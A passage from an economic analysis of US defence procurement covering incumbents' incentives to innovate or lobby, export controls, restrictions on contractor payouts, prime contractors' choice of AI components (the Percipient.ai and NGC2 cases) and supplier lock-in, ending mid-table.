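The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why a firm with a secure business may gain less from a new product than an outsider would. Suppose an existing aircraft earns its maker $100 million a year, and an uncrewed replacement would earn $120 million. The maker would gain only $20 million a year from the replacement because it would lose the existing $100 million, while a newcomer would gain the full $120 million. If development costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer will go ahead.

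This assumes that the incumbent's $100 million is safe. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist threatened by a newcomer may have a stronger reason to invest than the newcomer does. Suppose a newcomer develops the new aircraft, the old one stays on sale, and competition leaves the incumbent earning $30 million and the newcomer $60 million. An incumbent that is certain a rival is coming gains $90 million by developing the new aircraft first, because it earns $120 million instead of $30 million. The newcomer would gain only $60 million. The incumbent gains more because competition lowers prices, so two rivals together earn less than one firm would.

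Most cases lie between these two. If p is the chance that a newcomer will enter when the incumbent does nothing, then

incumbent's gain = 120 − [(1 − p) × 100 + p × 30] = 20 + 70p

With development costing 50, the incumbent should invest once p is above about 43 per cent.

In most industries p depends on rivals and customers, but in the weapons industry it depends largely on officials and members of Congress, whom a firm can lobby. Suppose p is 60 per cent, and lobbying that costs $5 million a year would cut it to 20 per cent.

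| Incumbent's choice | Expected earnings a year |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $58m |
| Develop the new aircraft | $70m |
| Lobby to protect the old one | $81m |

The figures are invented, and different ones could make development the best choice. But the example shows why a credible threat from newcomers may not make an incumbent innovate if it can deal with the threat more cheaply through politics.

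### Autonomous aircraft as a test

Lockheed Martin has the most to lose from uncrewed combat aircraft, because it makes the F-35. It warned investors that the fighter faced competition from "next-generation or other platforms". On Arrow's reasoning, the company should have been slow to develop a substitute, and some of the evidence fits. Neither of the firms that won production contracts for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft makes a crewed fighter. After Lockheed Martin lost the contest for the Air Force's next crewed fighter in March 2025, its chief executive, Jim Taiclet, proposed an upgraded F-35 that would offer 80 per cent of the new aircraft's capability for half the price. One would expect such an offer from an incumbent with a large existing business, but the company also had few alternatives after losing the contest.

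Other evidence doesn't fit this account. Lockheed Martin competed in the first round for the uncrewed jet and offered a stealthier design than the Air Force had asked for, which a firm would not do if it wanted the idea to fail. It had also bid to build the crewed fighter that would eventually replace its own. General Atomics, one of the winners, was not a newcomer, having sold the Predator and Reaper drones for decades.

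The established primes have since put their own money into autonomy. In September 2025 Lockheed Martin announced Vectis, a stealthy uncrewed combat jet that it is developing at its own expense. Northrop Grumman unveiled another, Project Talon, that December. Both announcements came after the Air Force had chosen its two first-round suppliers in 2024. This is roughly what Gilbert and Newbery would predict, since the newcomers' success had made them a real threat, but any firm would also do the same once it saw that a customer had started to buy.

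Boeing moved earlier. Its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed in Australia with the Australian government, first flew in 2021. Boeing's fighter business was ageing by then, so it had less to protect, which fits Arrow's account. General Dynamics is harder to explain, because submarines are its largest business but it is investing in uncrewed undersea vehicles, with a dedicated centre to build and test them.

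The most likely reason is that these machines mostly add to crewed ones rather than replace them. A small underwater drone cannot do the work of a nuclear submarine, and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft may help Lockheed Martin sell F-35s if it makes each one more useful. The replacement effect would start to matter if the Air Force proposed to buy fewer F-35s because uncrewed aircraft could do the job. The government still plans to buy 2,456, so this has not yet been tested.

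### Work in many districts

Members of Congress decide whether to keep funding a programme, and they care about jobs in their own districts. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year. Cancelling it would save taxpayers in each of the 435 House districts about $2.3 million a year. If the work is split evenly among suppliers in 100 districts, each of those districts would lose about $10 million of work a year. Representatives of those 100 districts have a strong reason to defend the programme, while the other 335 have little reason to spend time opposing it.

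Lockheed Martin advertises more than 1,900 American suppliers for the F-35, in nearly every state. General Dynamics has about 3,000 suppliers for its submarines. Supplier maps are useful to lobbyists, but they do not prove that a firm chose its suppliers for political reasons. A submarine contains an enormous number of specialised parts, and making them may require some 3,000 firms.

Software is at a disadvantage in Congress because a few hundred engineers in one city can write a program that the whole military uses. An AI system that would let the Pentagon buy fewer aircraft would therefore have fewer members of Congress defending it than the aircraft would. Newer defence firms are starting to create jobs in more places. Anduril said in January 2025 that it would build a weapons factory in Ohio and employ 4,000 people there. Besides producing weapons, the factory will give Ohio's members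 of Congress a reason to care about Anduril's contracts.

### Lobbying and the hiring of officials

The defence industry spent about $150 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles public disclosures. Each of the established primes typically reports spending between $10 million and $15 million a year. For Lockheed Martin, that is two or three cents for every $100 of sales to the US government. Palantir, a newer firm, reported more than $5 million in 2024, or more than 40 cents for every $100 of its roughly $1.2 billion in US government revenue. Its proportion may be higher because a lobbying office costs about the same however large the company is. Defence firms' political action committees and employees also give candidates a few tens of millions of dollars in each two-year election cycle, but no single committee can give a candidate more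 than $5,000 per election.

Contractors also hire former Pentagon officials. GAO found that in 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon within about the previous five years. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, found that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired between mid-2018 and mid-2023 went on to work for the arms industry in some form. The law bars retired generals and admirals from lobbying the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on rank, but they may still advise colleagues who lobby.

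Contractors have innocent reasons to hire former officials. A retired pilot knows what a cockpit display should look like, and a former contracting officer can keep a small firm from breaking rules it doesn't know about. Banning such moves would deprive the military of some of this knowledge and might discourage good people from working for the Pentagon. The concern is that officials who hope for a job at a prime have a reason not to antagonise it in the years before they leave, and if they avoid asking hard questions, no record will show it.

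### Access and changed decisions

There is good evidence that money and connections help people gain access to politicians. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress or senior staff took the meeting three to four times as often when the office was told that the attendees were donors. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients were evidently paying for the connection as well as for expertise.

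It is much less clear whether access changes decisions. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Firms tend to give to members who already support them, which makes donors look more powerful than they are. Votes are also a crude measure of influence, because a lobbyist may get more from a sentence in a committee report than from a floor vote.

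The prospect of a job with a contractor is known to have influenced at least one official's decisions. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job at Boeing while she was handling its proposal to lease tankers to the service. She pleaded guilty in 2004 and admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a parting gift to her future employer. She also admitted to favouring Boeing in earlier deals. The court sentenced her to nine months in prison. Because this was a crime that came to light, it doesn't show how often the hope of a job influences officials who break no law.

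### The drone that Congress kept

In January 2012 the Air Force proposed to retire 18 Global Hawks, large uncrewed surveillance aircraft that Northrop Grumman had recently built. It had concluded that the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the 1950s, could do the work for less, and it expected to save $2.5 billion over five years. Northrop Grumman lobbied hard against the plan. Congress required the Air Force to keep the Global Hawks flying through 2014.

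The Global Hawk case is unusual because the threatened system was the uncrewed one. It suggests that political protection goes to whatever a firm is already selling, whether the technology is old or new. Congress plainly overrode the military, but it is harder to show that lobbying was the reason. Members with Global Hawk bases or factories in their states or districts had their own reasons to protect it, and some commanders wanted more surveillance of every kind.

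Congress's decision to keep the Global Hawk was not obviously wrong. By 2014 the drone's cost per flying hour had fallen, and the Air Force proposed to retire the U-2 instead. Part of the fall came from flying the drones more, which spread fixed costs over more hours, so keeping them helped make them look cost-effective. Congress then also protected the U-2, which Lockheed Martin had built. The Air Force ended up paying for two fleets after saying in successive budgets that it needed only one or the other.

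### Why firms want to export

A firm that relies on one government can reduce its risk by selling to other buyers. Suppose it spends $600 million of its own money developing an uncrewed jet and then earns $4 million on each one it sells. An American order for 100 aircraft would earn it $400 million, leaving a loss of $200 million. Selling another 100 abroad would turn that loss into a $200 million profit. If the Pentagon had paid for the development, the American order alone would have been profitable, and exports would have added to the profit.

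Private funding therefore makes both newer defence firms and established primes with projects such as Vectis more eager to export. The American buyer also gains from exports, because foreign orders help cover the factory's overhead and can keep a production line open between American orders. Twelve countries are buying the F-35 through foreign military sales, and seven more are buying it as partners in the programme. In 2025 these buyers signalled that they wanted 72 more aircraft than they had planned.

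Orders from outside the United States made up 27 per cent of the $86 billion backlog at Boeing's defence unit in early 2026 (Boeing, 2026). In the same quarter, Boeing announced a partnership with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, to offer the MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Germany. A German partner makes the offer more attractive because governments like to spend defence money at home. The partnership also gives Rheinmetall an interest in the sale and, depending on the terms, some knowledge of how the aircraft works.

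Many buyers openly make a purchase conditional on an offset, a promise by the seller to support the buyer's own industry. According to its *Commitments and Contingencies*, RTX had offset obligations with a notional value of about $13 billion at the end of 2025. That was slightly more than its sales to foreign governments for the whole year. An offset can be harmless, such as buying aircraft seats from a local supplier. It can also involve producing defence equipment locally, which spreads technical skills that a government cannot take back later.

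### Who gets the technology

A firm that wants more foreign sales has a reason to press its government for looser export rules, and American drone makers did so for years. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries, members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review sales of large drones case by case, as it does sales of crewed fighters. By then Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 of General Atomics' MQ-9 drones.

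The makers had a fair argument for exports, because when Washington refused to sell armed drones to Gulf states, several bought Chinese ones, and the United States lost both the sales and any influence over how the buyers used the aircraft. But this only justifies selling what a rival would supply anyway, and a company has an incentive to overstate how good the rival's product is. The company also keeps the whole profit from a sale but suffers little of the harm if the buyer uses the drone on civilians or the technology reaches an enemy.

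AI weakens one of the usual safeguards on arms exports, the buyer's continuing dependence on the supplier. A foreign air force needs American spare parts to keep a fighter flying, so Washington can gradually ground the aircraft by withholding them. Washington has less leverage over a drone whose software runs without the supplier's help. A buyer that obtained the software in usable form could copy it into drones that the United States never approved. It could also retrain the software to recognise different targets, which would change what the weapon does without new hardware.

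However, the seller's commercial interest sometimes supports control. A company that hopes to charge for updates does not want customers copying its software, so it will probably lock the code, which also suits the government. The two interests conflict when a valuable customer will place a large order only if it gets the source code, local training or local production. The company then has to weigh the sale against the risk of copying years later, and a firm that needs exports to recover its own development costs will find it hard to refuse. An export licence that covers later updates and retraining, as well as the original aircraft, would leave less of that choice to the seller.

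### The order of January 2026

Exports bring in money, and firms have often passed much of their money on to shareholders, either through dividends or through buybacks, in which a firm buys its own shares and so raises the value of those that remain. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to stop underperforming contractors from making such payouts (Trump 2026, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*). Under the order, the secretary identifies makers of critical weapons, supplies and equipment that have paid dividends or bought back shares while performing badly, investing too little of their own capital or producing too slowly. A firm on the list has 15 days to offer a board-approved remediation plan. If the plan is inadequate, the secretary may use any existing agreement with the firm, the government's contract rights or the Defense Production Act,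 a 1950 law that lets the government direct industrial production.

The order also gave the Pentagon 60 days to start writing the restriction into future contracts. The new clauses are supposed to tie executives' bonuses to on-time delivery and higher production, and to bar bonuses based on short-term measures such as free cash flow. The secretary may also freeze base salaries at underperforming firms, except for inflation adjustments, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Executive Order on “Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting”* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors.

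The order does not define underperformance, insufficient investment or insufficient speed. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Issues Executive Order “Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting”* (2026), pointed out that no standard contract term or regulation allowed the Pentagon to ban a dividend because it judged a contractor's work poor. It expected the order to work at first as leverage, and to gain legal force only as new clauses entered contracts. Contractors would find those clauses very hard to refuse, because the government writes the rules and can end a contract whenever it likes.

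American officials often promote a company's weapons to foreign governments. Without needing a new contract clause, the secretary can consider withdrawing that support from an underperforming firm. Latham & Watkins thought that the government could do this quickly and that a firm would have little recourse in court. The threat would matter much more to Lockheed Martin, which makes up to 28 per cent of its sales abroad, than to General Dynamics, which makes 10 per cent. Withdrawing support could also work against the aim of getting more weapons built, since it would take away orders that help to pay for the factory.

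### Payouts and investment

The complaint behind the order has some support. A 2023 Pentagon study of contractors' finances found that they paid shareholders a 73 per cent larger share of revenue in the 2010s than in the decade before, while the share they spent on their own research and capital investment fell.

Lockheed Martin's capital spending fell from $1.69 billion in 2023 to $1.65 billion in 2025, while its sales rose from $67.6 billion to $75.0 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Over the same period, the annual dividend rose from $12.15 to $13.35 a share, and buybacks helped cut the number of shares from 240 million to 229 million. The 2025 dividend alone cost about $3.1 billion, nearly twice the company's capital spending that year.

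Northrop Grumman's capital spending fell from $1.78 billion in 2023 to $1.45 billion in 2025, even though its sales grew. But its space business accounts for the whole fall, and cutting investment there was ordinary management because space sales were shrinking. Raytheon's cut is harder to excuse. It makes missiles that the Pentagon wants in larger numbers, and its capital spending fell from $771 million in 2024 to $644 million in 2025 while its sales rose.

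Boeing provides a rough test of what a ban on payouts would achieve, because it has paid no dividend on its ordinary shares since early 2020 and has not bought back shares since 2019. Its defence unit's capital spending rose from $192 million in 2023 to $373 million in 2025, but its tanker was late and faulty throughout the years without payouts. Boeing stopped the payouts because it was in trouble, so it is not a fair comparison with a healthy firm. Even so, the tanker's problems came from its design and pricing, which withholding money from shareholders could not fix.

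### Why a firm might not build the factory

Firms can have good reason to return cash to shareholders instead of building new plants. Suppose a missile maker could spend $400 million on a factory that would earn $80 million a year for as long as the Pentagon keeps ordering. The firm thinks it equally likely that orders will last ten years or that Congress will end them after two. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, the factory's expected earnings are worth about $340 million today, so the firm would lose $60 million on average by building it.

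A ban on dividends does not change this calculation, because the firm could still leave the money in the bank, repay debt or buy another company. The ban does make idle cash less attractive to shareholders, who might then accept a factory that loses a little money, but only if they were confident the ban would last.

The buyer could solve the problem more directly by promising to keep ordering. Guaranteed earnings of $80 million a year for seven years are worth about $417 million at the same discount rate, enough to justify the factory. The Pentagon has begun to do this. Lockheed Martin told investors that the government was moving towards longer contracts and might replace some yearly negotiations with multi-year purchases, and Boeing signed a seven-year agreement in early 2026 to expand production of the seeker for the PAC-3 interceptor missile. The Pentagon is therefore partly to blame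 for low investment, because it expected suppliers to invest for a decade of production while it placed orders one year at a time.

### What has happened since the order

The order's visible effect has been on the firms' own choices. In its 2025 annual filing, Lockheed Martin told investors that it expected a new contract clause during 2026, and that the restrictions would apply only after the Pentagon found that a contractor had missed identified performance requirements. Northrop Grumman warned that the government could temporarily bar it from buying back shares or paying dividends if future contracts included such terms.

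Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued in August that the order was working. Their staff found that Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics spent 36 per cent less on dividends and buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*. The firms' finances remained strong, and many had raised capital spending.

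The senators cited a change in spending, not a penalty imposed by the Pentagon. The order probably contributed, because four firms are unlikely to have cut payouts together by coincidence just after a presidential threat. But one quarter is a short period, and companies can easily move buybacks between quarters. Rising demand for weapons had also given them more reason to invest. General Dynamics announced higher capital spending for 2026, on top of the nearly $1.2 billion it had invested in 2025, but it had been enlarging its submarine yards for several years before the order. The staff analysis also came from two sponsors of a bill to make the restrictions permanent.

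### The Senate's attempt to make it law

A future president can cancel an executive order, which is one reason to pass a law. Lee and Warren introduced their bill with Josh Hawley, another Republican, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a version to its annual defence bill. Contractors would have to submit plans for expanding production, and those that failed to meet the requirements could face limits on payments to shareholders. The committee also approved broader language that would bar the Pentagon from awarding contracts to companies that pay dividends or buy back shares, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver, according to *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks* (Jamison, 2026).

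The Aerospace Industries Association, the main trade body for the primes, replied that the measure would discourage investment and make it harder to attract new firms to defence work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it an unwarranted intrusion into the free market. In August, Lee and Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask for his support, and complained that the industry was fighting hard to remove the provision. The dispute is an example of firms using politics to protect their earnings, although the senators were also using politics to impose costs on firms.

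The Chamber's objection is mostly a matter of principle, but the association's point about new firms deserves more attention. A large software company might earn 1 per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon and pay billions of dollars in dividends each year. If a late military project could put all those dividends at risk, it would make sense for the company to leave the defence market. A prime such as Lockheed Martin, which depends on the Pentagon for 63 per cent of its sales, does not have that choice. The law firm Reed Smith also warned that the order might discourage some companies from working for the Pentagon. The restriction could therefore drive away the suppliers the Pentagon most wants to attract, including commercial AI companies, and leave the established primes with fewer rivals.

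The restriction would affect start-ups that reinvest everything and pay no dividends less, at least until their investors wanted some money back. A narrower rule could limit the harm to diversified companies by capping any restriction at the profit the firm makes on military work. That profit would be hard to calculate for companies that share engineers and factories between military and civilian products, and the cap would give them a reason to shift overhead between the two, as Rogerson's defence firms did.

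The industry's claim that the measure would discourage investment is weaker for the established primes. Investors do pay less for shares in a company that may have to stop its dividend, which makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. But Lockheed Martin had $6.9 billion of free cash flow in 2025, after capital spending, so it could build a factory without selling shares if it had reason to expect that orders would continue.

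Seven-year agreements give it that reason, but unlike a ban on dividends, they also weaken its incentive to develop a better missile. A firm with seven years of guaranteed orders for its present missile knows that a rival is unlikely to displace it in that time. In the earlier formula, the chance of a newcomer entering is then close to zero, so the incumbent gains only $20 million from developing something better. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by guaranteeing the total number of missiles it will buy from a factory while keeping the right to change the design, or by holding back part of the order for a second supplier.

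## When the prime contractor chooses the AI suppliers

A second supplier could make only the missile's seeker or software. It would then usually sell to the prime instead of the Pentagon, and the prime may want that work for itself.

Suppose a prime is assembling an intelligence system under a cost-plus contract, and one component has to recognise vehicles in satellite images. A specialist firm sells a finished product for $10 million. The prime could build its own for $30 million, of which $10 million would cover overhead it has to pay anyway. Its fee is 8 per cent of the estimated cost.

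| | Buy from the specialist | Build in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the component | $10m | $30m |
| Prime's fee | $0.8m | $2.4m |
| Contribution to the prime's overhead | none | $10m |
| Government pays | $10.8m | $32.4m |

The prime gains $11.6 million by building in-house, and the government pays $21.6 million more. Paying the same fee either way would remove only $1.6 million of that gain. In-house work also builds the skills for later bids that Williamson described, and it keeps a possible rival away from the customer.

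A fixed price reverses the incentive. If the government has already agreed to pay $32.4 million, the prime makes $12.4 million by buying the component, after covering its overhead, and only $2.4 million by building it. It would then refuse the specialist's product only if letting a rival in might cost it more than $10 million of later business.

Building in-house is sometimes the right choice for the government too. The specialist's product may not run on a classified network, or may need so much adaptation that it saves nothing. The prime is usually best placed to judge this, so the government has trouble telling a sound engineering decision from a self-interested one.

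### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

American procurement rules use the term "organisational conflict of interest" for cases where a firm's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. Contracting officers look for three situations:

- A firm helps to write a specification and then competes to meet it, so it can shape the requirement around its own product.
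- A firm evaluates its own products, or a competitor's, on the government's behalf.
- A firm has learned something from earlier government work that other bidders do not know.

An officer who finds such a conflict can bar the firm from the later contract, or require it to separate the people who hold the sensitive information from those writing the bid.

These rules have traditionally been strictest for advisers. A firm that directs the engineering of a system without being responsible for the finished product normally may not supply the system or its main components. The ban does not cover a prime that is responsible for the whole system, since that responsibility should make it want good parts. That reasoning works well under a fixed-price contract, but a prime on a cost-plus contract can choose a worse part and still have the government pay for the repairs.

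### Future Combat Systems

The Army tried this arrangement on a very large scale with Future Combat Systems, a planned family of crewed vehicles, drones, robots and sensors linked by one network. In 2002 it chose Boeing, working with the technology contractor SAIC, as "lead systems integrator". Boeing had a broader role than an ordinary prime contractor. It helped the Army define the requirements, ran the subcontract competitions and managed the integration of the parts, because the Army did not think it had enough skilled staff to do this itself.

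GAO reported in 2007 that the Army and Boeing worked together almost as partners, and warned that this could weaken the Army's oversight over time. The fee made the problem worse, because Boeing and SAIC could earn more than 80 per cent of the $2.3 billion by the design review planned for 2011, before the Army had seen the prototypes work together.

The Army first expected Boeing to stay out of production, which would have given the company less reason to favour any particular product. The Army later planned to give Boeing the early production work as well, and GAO warned that this made oversight even harder. Boeing was also developing the software meant to connect everything. The estimated code for the whole programme grew from about 34 million lines to about 95 million.

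Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the programme in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. He thought the vehicles did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he criticised the contract's fee terms. GAO had also found that the Army started development with immature technologies and unsettled requirements, which could have made the programme fail under any integrator. The case does not show that self-dealing caused the failure, because GAO's evidence concerned the risk that Boeing would favour itself, and Army officials took part in choosing the main subcontractors.

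Congress nevertheless restricted the use of lead systems integrators in stages. A 2006 law barred them, with some exceptions, from having a direct financial interest in the individual parts of the systems they were integrating. In January 2008 Congress banned the Pentagon from hiring new ones for major systems from October 2010, and told it to rebuild its own workforce. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 required the Pentagon to make ordinary primes consider outside suppliers fairly for major components, and to monitor how they decided between building and buying. It also singled out primes that award software integration work to their own affiliates.

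### Percipient.ai and the SAFFIRE contract

The best-documented AI case began in 2020, when the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery for the military, asked for bids on a contract called SAFFIRE. The agency wanted a repository to store and share its data, and computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. In January 2021 the NGA gave the whole contract to CACI, a large government technology contractor, and a week later ordered the computer vision system from the company.

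Percipient.ai, a Californian company founded in 2017, sold a computer vision product called Mirage. It had nothing to offer for the repository, so it did not bid. Instead it relied on a 1994 law that requires agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". After the award, the law also requires agencies to make primes use commercial components where practicable. On most non-commercial contracts above $5 million, agencies must ensure that the prime researches the market first.

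*En Banc Opening Brief of Plaintiff-Appellant Percipient.ai, Inc* (Hume, Kaplan, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) gives Percipient's account of the next two years. When Percipient asked for an evaluation, NGA referred the company to CACI, where a representative said "that ship has sailed". NGA called this an "unfortunate miscommunication" and promised that CACI would consider commercial products before developing new software. Percipient gave a short demonstration but never got the detailed evaluation it expected. In October 2021 it learned informally that CACI was going to develop the software.

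NGA ran its own test of Mirage in 2022, and Percipient spent more than $1 million in time and resources on the test agreement. Mirage performed as the company had described, but the agency had assessed it as a machine learning platform, not as the analyst tool SAFFIRE needed. NGA refused Percipient's offer to extend the test at no cost, and the company sued in January 2023.

CACI (2025) gave the Supreme Court a different account. It said that it and NGA had tested Mirage extensively over two years and found it unsuitable, because software the government already had did more. It said it had therefore updated government-owned software instead of starting afresh. It also said that Percipient had ignored NGA's requests for information before the competition, and could have bid jointly with a firm that could build the repository. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*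 (2025) supports CACI and attributes to CACI the finding that Mirage was inferior.

If CACI is right, Mirage may have been the worse product, and updating software that the government owned may have been the better choice and would have avoided a new licence. But CACI made the comparison and would also do the work if Mirage failed it, and according to Percipient, NGA's own test did not settle the question. NGA could have avoided much of this problem by buying the repository and the computer vision separately, or by testing Mirage against SAFFIRE's requirements itself.

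### What the courts decided

The Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts, dismissed the suit because the law bars most challenges to individual orders under an existing contract. In 2024 a panel of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, voted two to one to revive it. The full court then took over the case to decide only who may sue.

In August 2025 the Federal Circuit ruled by seven votes to four that only an actual or prospective bidder for the government's contract may bring such a suit. The majority, quoted by Fed Circuit Blog, said Congress had shown no intention of widening this group when it wrote the present law in 1996. Judge Kara Stoll, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the law separately allows objections to any violation connected with a procurement, and that a firm harmed by such a violation has an interest in it even if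 the firm did not bid. The court ruled only on standing, the right to bring a case. It did not decide whether NGA had broken the law or whether CACI had evaluated Mirage fairly, and no trial has tested either side's account.

Percipient asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, with support from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), the data company Snowflake and other commercial suppliers, who would benefit from a wider right to sue. The court declined on January 12, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*. The refusal leaves the Federal Circuit's ruling in force but is not a judgment on the merits. The computer vision order was already due to expire 18 days later, and the government had no plans to extend it.

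Firms in Percipient's position still have other options. Palantir sued the Army before the contract for an intelligence system was awarded, arguing that the Army had not properly considered commercial products. Palantir won in 2018, and the Army later tested and bought its software. The Department of Justice argued that Percipient could have done the same by objecting that NGA had not offered the computer vision work as a separate contract. Percipient could also have joined a bidding team.

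Both options require the specialist to act before the agency chooses a prime, and so before any prime has decided to build its own product. A firm that waits for the evaluation it has been promised may therefore wait too long. Joining a team also means persuading a potential prime to choose the specialist's product over its own, so the specialist faces the original problem earlier. The law still requires the agency to make the prime consider commercial products, but if the agency doesn't enforce this requirement, the firm with the strongest reason to complain usually can't sue.

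### Next Generation Command and Control

In their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court, Percipient's lawyers, Clement, Hume and Kaplan (2025), blamed the primes' lack of expertise as well as their incentives. They put the chance that a prime is expert in cutting-edge technology such as AI at "exactly nil". That is an exaggeration, but it raises the question of whether a newer firm that specialises in such technology would be a fairer integrator.

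The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to connect soldiers, sensors and weapons through one system with four layers: radios and satellite links, computing hardware, shared data, and the applications that soldiers use. For nearly a year, a team led by Anduril and another led by Lockheed Martin developed competing versions with different Army divisions. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer. By October Anduril had a contract worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion over five years, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).

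Anduril had already developed Lattice, the software at the centre of the system, so it has much less reason than a cost-plus prime to add labour hours. But owning a finished product gives a firm a reason to choose it over a rival's. Suppose a lead firm has to choose a $10 million component, and supplying a copy of its own would cost it $1 million. It makes $9 million by choosing its own product, and $0.8 million if it earns an 8 per cent fee on a rival's. The government pays about the same either way, so an auditor looking for inflated costs would find nothing wrong, even if soldiers got the worse product.

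Anduril also makes drones and sensors, so it competes with firms whose equipment has to connect to the data layer it leads. It could gain by making its own products easier to connect than theirs, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Lawrence reported that soldiers at a July exercise were using new drones that were not yet connected to NGC2, but new equipment often takes time to integrate. Published interfaces could limit the problem and are also relevant to the wider question of lock-in.

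In NGC2, the Army has kept several of the choices that it gave to Boeing in Future Combat Systems. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that a separate Army manager is responsible for each of the four layers. In October the Army itself awarded nine companies $93.6 million for one year to write applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*), so they do not need Anduril to hire them. One is part of General Dynamics. Another is Air, formerly Govini, which had worked on NGC2 from the start and now has its own contract worth up to $200 million over five years (Edwards, 2026, *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2 Software Delivery*).

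Contracting directly can also save money. The U.S. Army said that merging more than 120 purchasing arrangements for Anduril's products into one contract ended "pass-through charges", the amounts a prime adds when it resells a subcontractor's work.

Anduril has said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system. Anduril can easily support this principle because it leads the layer on which the applications depend, but the Army's contracts are broadly consistent with it. However, the separation is incomplete. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril and Lockheed Martin would still each lead the work in one division, including tailoring applications and developing new ones. Either company could favour its own products there.

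The Army also lacks some of the information it would need to manage the parts separately. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of the 2032 fiscal year, but GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule of which units would receive it in which year and no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost. The Pentagon agreed to produce both. Until it does, the Army will find it hard to judge whether replacing one supplier's layer would save money.

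### The case for one accountable integrator

Dividing the work among many suppliers makes it harder to tell who is responsible when something fails. A system with ten components has 45 pairs that may not work together. If an application shows an enemy vehicle in the wrong place, its maker can blame the data, and the data supplier can blame the radio. The government then has to work out who is right. With a single prime, the government can leave that dispute to the prime and insist on a working system.

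When the government chooses a component for the prime, it takes back some of the risk of delay or poor performance. If NGA had ordered CACI to use Mirage and it had arrived late or worked badly, CACI could have asked for more time and money. A prime that is responsible for the result has a fair claim to choose the parts. The government objects to suits by would-be subcontractors partly for the same reason. Federal contracts include many obligations, such as preferences for American supplies and for hiring veterans, and the Justice Department feared that outsiders could sue over any of them even when the agency was satisfied. Judge Raymond Clevenger, who dissented when the three-judge panel revived Percipient's case, pointed to the vast number of firms that could claim to have a suitable part for a battleship.

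The argument is strongest when the prime loses money if the system fails, so it is weaker for cost-plus work. The government also needs enough engineers of its own to check the prime's reasons. The Army hired Boeing partly because it lacked those engineers, and then depended on Boeing for much of the information it needed to supervise the work.

An agency could compare AI components itself before it lets a cost-plus prime start building. NGA could have tested Mirage, the existing government software and any other candidates on the same hidden set of images, and asked its own analysts to use each for a week. CACI would still have been responsible for the finished system and could have rejected the winning product if it would not run on NGA's network, but it would have had to demonstrate the problem to NGA's engineers before charging for an alternative.

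## Lock-in through data, software and interfaces

Lock-in occurs when changing supplier would cost the buyer so much that the present supplier can charge more or deliver less. An agency can compare AI components cheaply before a prime contractor starts building. Once soldiers rely on a component, replacing it means converting data, rebuilding interfaces with other systems and retraining people, and the supplier knows this when it negotiates the next contract.

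### How much a locked-in supplier can charge

Lock-in has a limit, because at some price the buyer does better by leaving:

highest price = rival's price + cost of switching

Suppose the Army uses a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage, and the support contract is about to expire. A rival would do the work for $50 million, but switching would cost the Army another $30 million. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $80 million. If the work costs the supplier $45 million, it can make a profit of up to $35 million, compared with about $5 million if switching were free.

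The supplier can also charge $50 million and give worse service, as long as the Army loses less than $30 million from the delays and faults. If there is no rival, the limit is the system's value to the buyer, which is very high for a country's main fighter aircraft.

Under this formula, the supplier also gains by making switching harder. If a proprietary file format costs $1 million to develop and would cost the Army $5 million to convert, it raises the highest price the supplier can charge by $5 million. Officials will struggle to object, because a proprietary format may also be faster or easier to write, and only the supplier's engineers know why they chose it.

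Lock-in does not always raise the total cost of a deal, because firms may underbid for the first contract to get the later profits. If several firms compete hard, the Army could recover most of the $30 million in advance through lower initial bids. But this requires bidders and officials to foresee the later costs, and the Pentagon has often not known which data it would need or even which data it already owned.

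### Data rights

The main source of lock-in for weapons is technical data, such as drawings, manuals and source code. In the United States, the government's rights over this data depend mostly on who paid for the development.

| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
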